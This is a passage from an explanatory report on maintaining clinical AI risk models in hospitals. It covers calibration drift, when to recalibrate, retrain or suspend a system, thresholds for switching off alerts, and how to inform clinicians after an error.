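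The log can also give clinicians the feedback they lack. A monthly note might read, "You dismissed 12 pneumonia alerts, and four of those patients had pneumonia. You followed 30, and nine of those patients did not have it." Reporting only the dismissed alerts would teach staff the risk of overriding alerts but not the risk of following them.

### How calibration drifts

A model can become less accurate without anyone changing it. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one large health care organization for 18 to 24 months. The calibration slope, which is the multiplier b in the recalibration formula, should be 1. A lower value means the scores are too extreme.

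| System | Calibration slope before launch, in the first six months, and later | AUROC at the same times |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 |
| Sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 |

In the first two systems, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUROC had barely moved. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the change late. The later figures for the deterioration model include an intercept of −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fit, a score of 80 percent by then corresponded to a risk of about 65 percent.

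Calibration worsened most when more inputs were missing or arrived late, and this was only weakly related to changes in patients' demographics. In the two systems that recorded how clinicians responded to alerts, those responses had no significant association with calibration, so an override rate would have been a poor warning that calibration was worsening. These associations come from one organization, but they suggest a practical routine of counting missing and late inputs every day, because outcomes took 3 to 14 days to become available for sepsis and two to eight weeks for the clinic diagnoses.

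### When to recalibrate and when to suspend

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting the recalibration formula to 6 to 12 months of local admissions, then checking the slope, the intercept and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter. The hospital refits the formula when any of these measures leaves a range the hospital set in advance.

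In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang found that updating the intercept alone was more reliable than refitting the whole model when there were few recent outcomes and the error was roughly uniform. *Learning from drops* describes a similar progression from small to large updates. The table adds cases where updating is the wrong response.

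| What the checks show | What to do |
|---|---|
| All risks too high or too low, ranking still good | Adjust the intercept |
| Scores too extreme or too cautious, ranking still good | Adjust the intercept and slope |
| Ranking has become worse | Revise or retrain the model |
| One group of patients does badly | Correct the model for that group, or stop using it there |
| Inputs suddenly missing or late | Hide affected scores and repair the data feed |
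| Serious errors with no known cause | Suspend the system |

Hospitals should check a model's performance separately for patient subgroups, because an update that improves the average can leave one group worse off. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which followed models of surgical complications over ten years, notes that hospitals usually monitor and update a model for all patients together. Hospitals should also look for the cause of a problem before changing the model, as the debate about reflexive recalibration showed.

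A rule for suspending AI alerts has to allow for chance. If a ward gets 30 alerts a month and two thirds are normally correct, about one month in six will have 17 or fewer correct alerts (57 percent or less) even when nothing is wrong. Chance alone would produce 12 or fewer in well under 1 percent of months, so a month that bad is a good reason to switch the alerts off while someone investigates. A single error can be enough if it reveals a fault that could harm the next patient, such as results appearing in the wrong record.

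Somebody on duty must be able to turn the system off. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for health care facilities, says that the people who oversee a system need both the authority and the technical means to do so. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire their models, so hospitals have few published examples to copy. After a repair or a new version, hospitals should put the system through another silent run.

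### What to tell clinicians after an error

There is little direct evidence on how to restore clinicians' trust after an AI makes a mistake. The closest comes from a study by Li and Steyvers, in which participants played a game with coloured dots. When the AI was overconfident, participants' baseline trust responded more strongly to wrong predictions than to right ones (the estimated learning rates were 0.46 and 0.29). Right predictions had the larger effect when the AI was underconfident. Trust can therefore recover if people see that a system is right more often than they expected, though the game was very different from a clinical error such as a missed pneumonia.

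The hospital should first establish whether the error was an expected one. If a third of alerts are normally false, one more false alert is no reason to change anything, and staff need to hear that figure again. A fault calls for a prompt message about which patients it affected and what clinicians should do now. For example:

> From March 3 to March 9, the pneumonia system received no oxygen readings from Ward 6 and treated the missing values as normal. Its scores for 41 patients may have been too low. Physicians have reviewed all 41 and started treatment for two. The score is turned off on Ward 6, so please assess patients there without it. The fault did not affect other wards. We do not yet know why the readings stopped.

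Once the silent run is complete, a second message can give the cause of the fault, the repair and the new results, such as "44 of 66 alerts were right, the same share as before the fault." Clinicians can check these details, unlike a general assurance that the system is safe again. The hospital should then watch for staff dismissing correct alerts, as well as following wrong ones, because clinicians who remember the failure may keep rejecting good results long after the repair.
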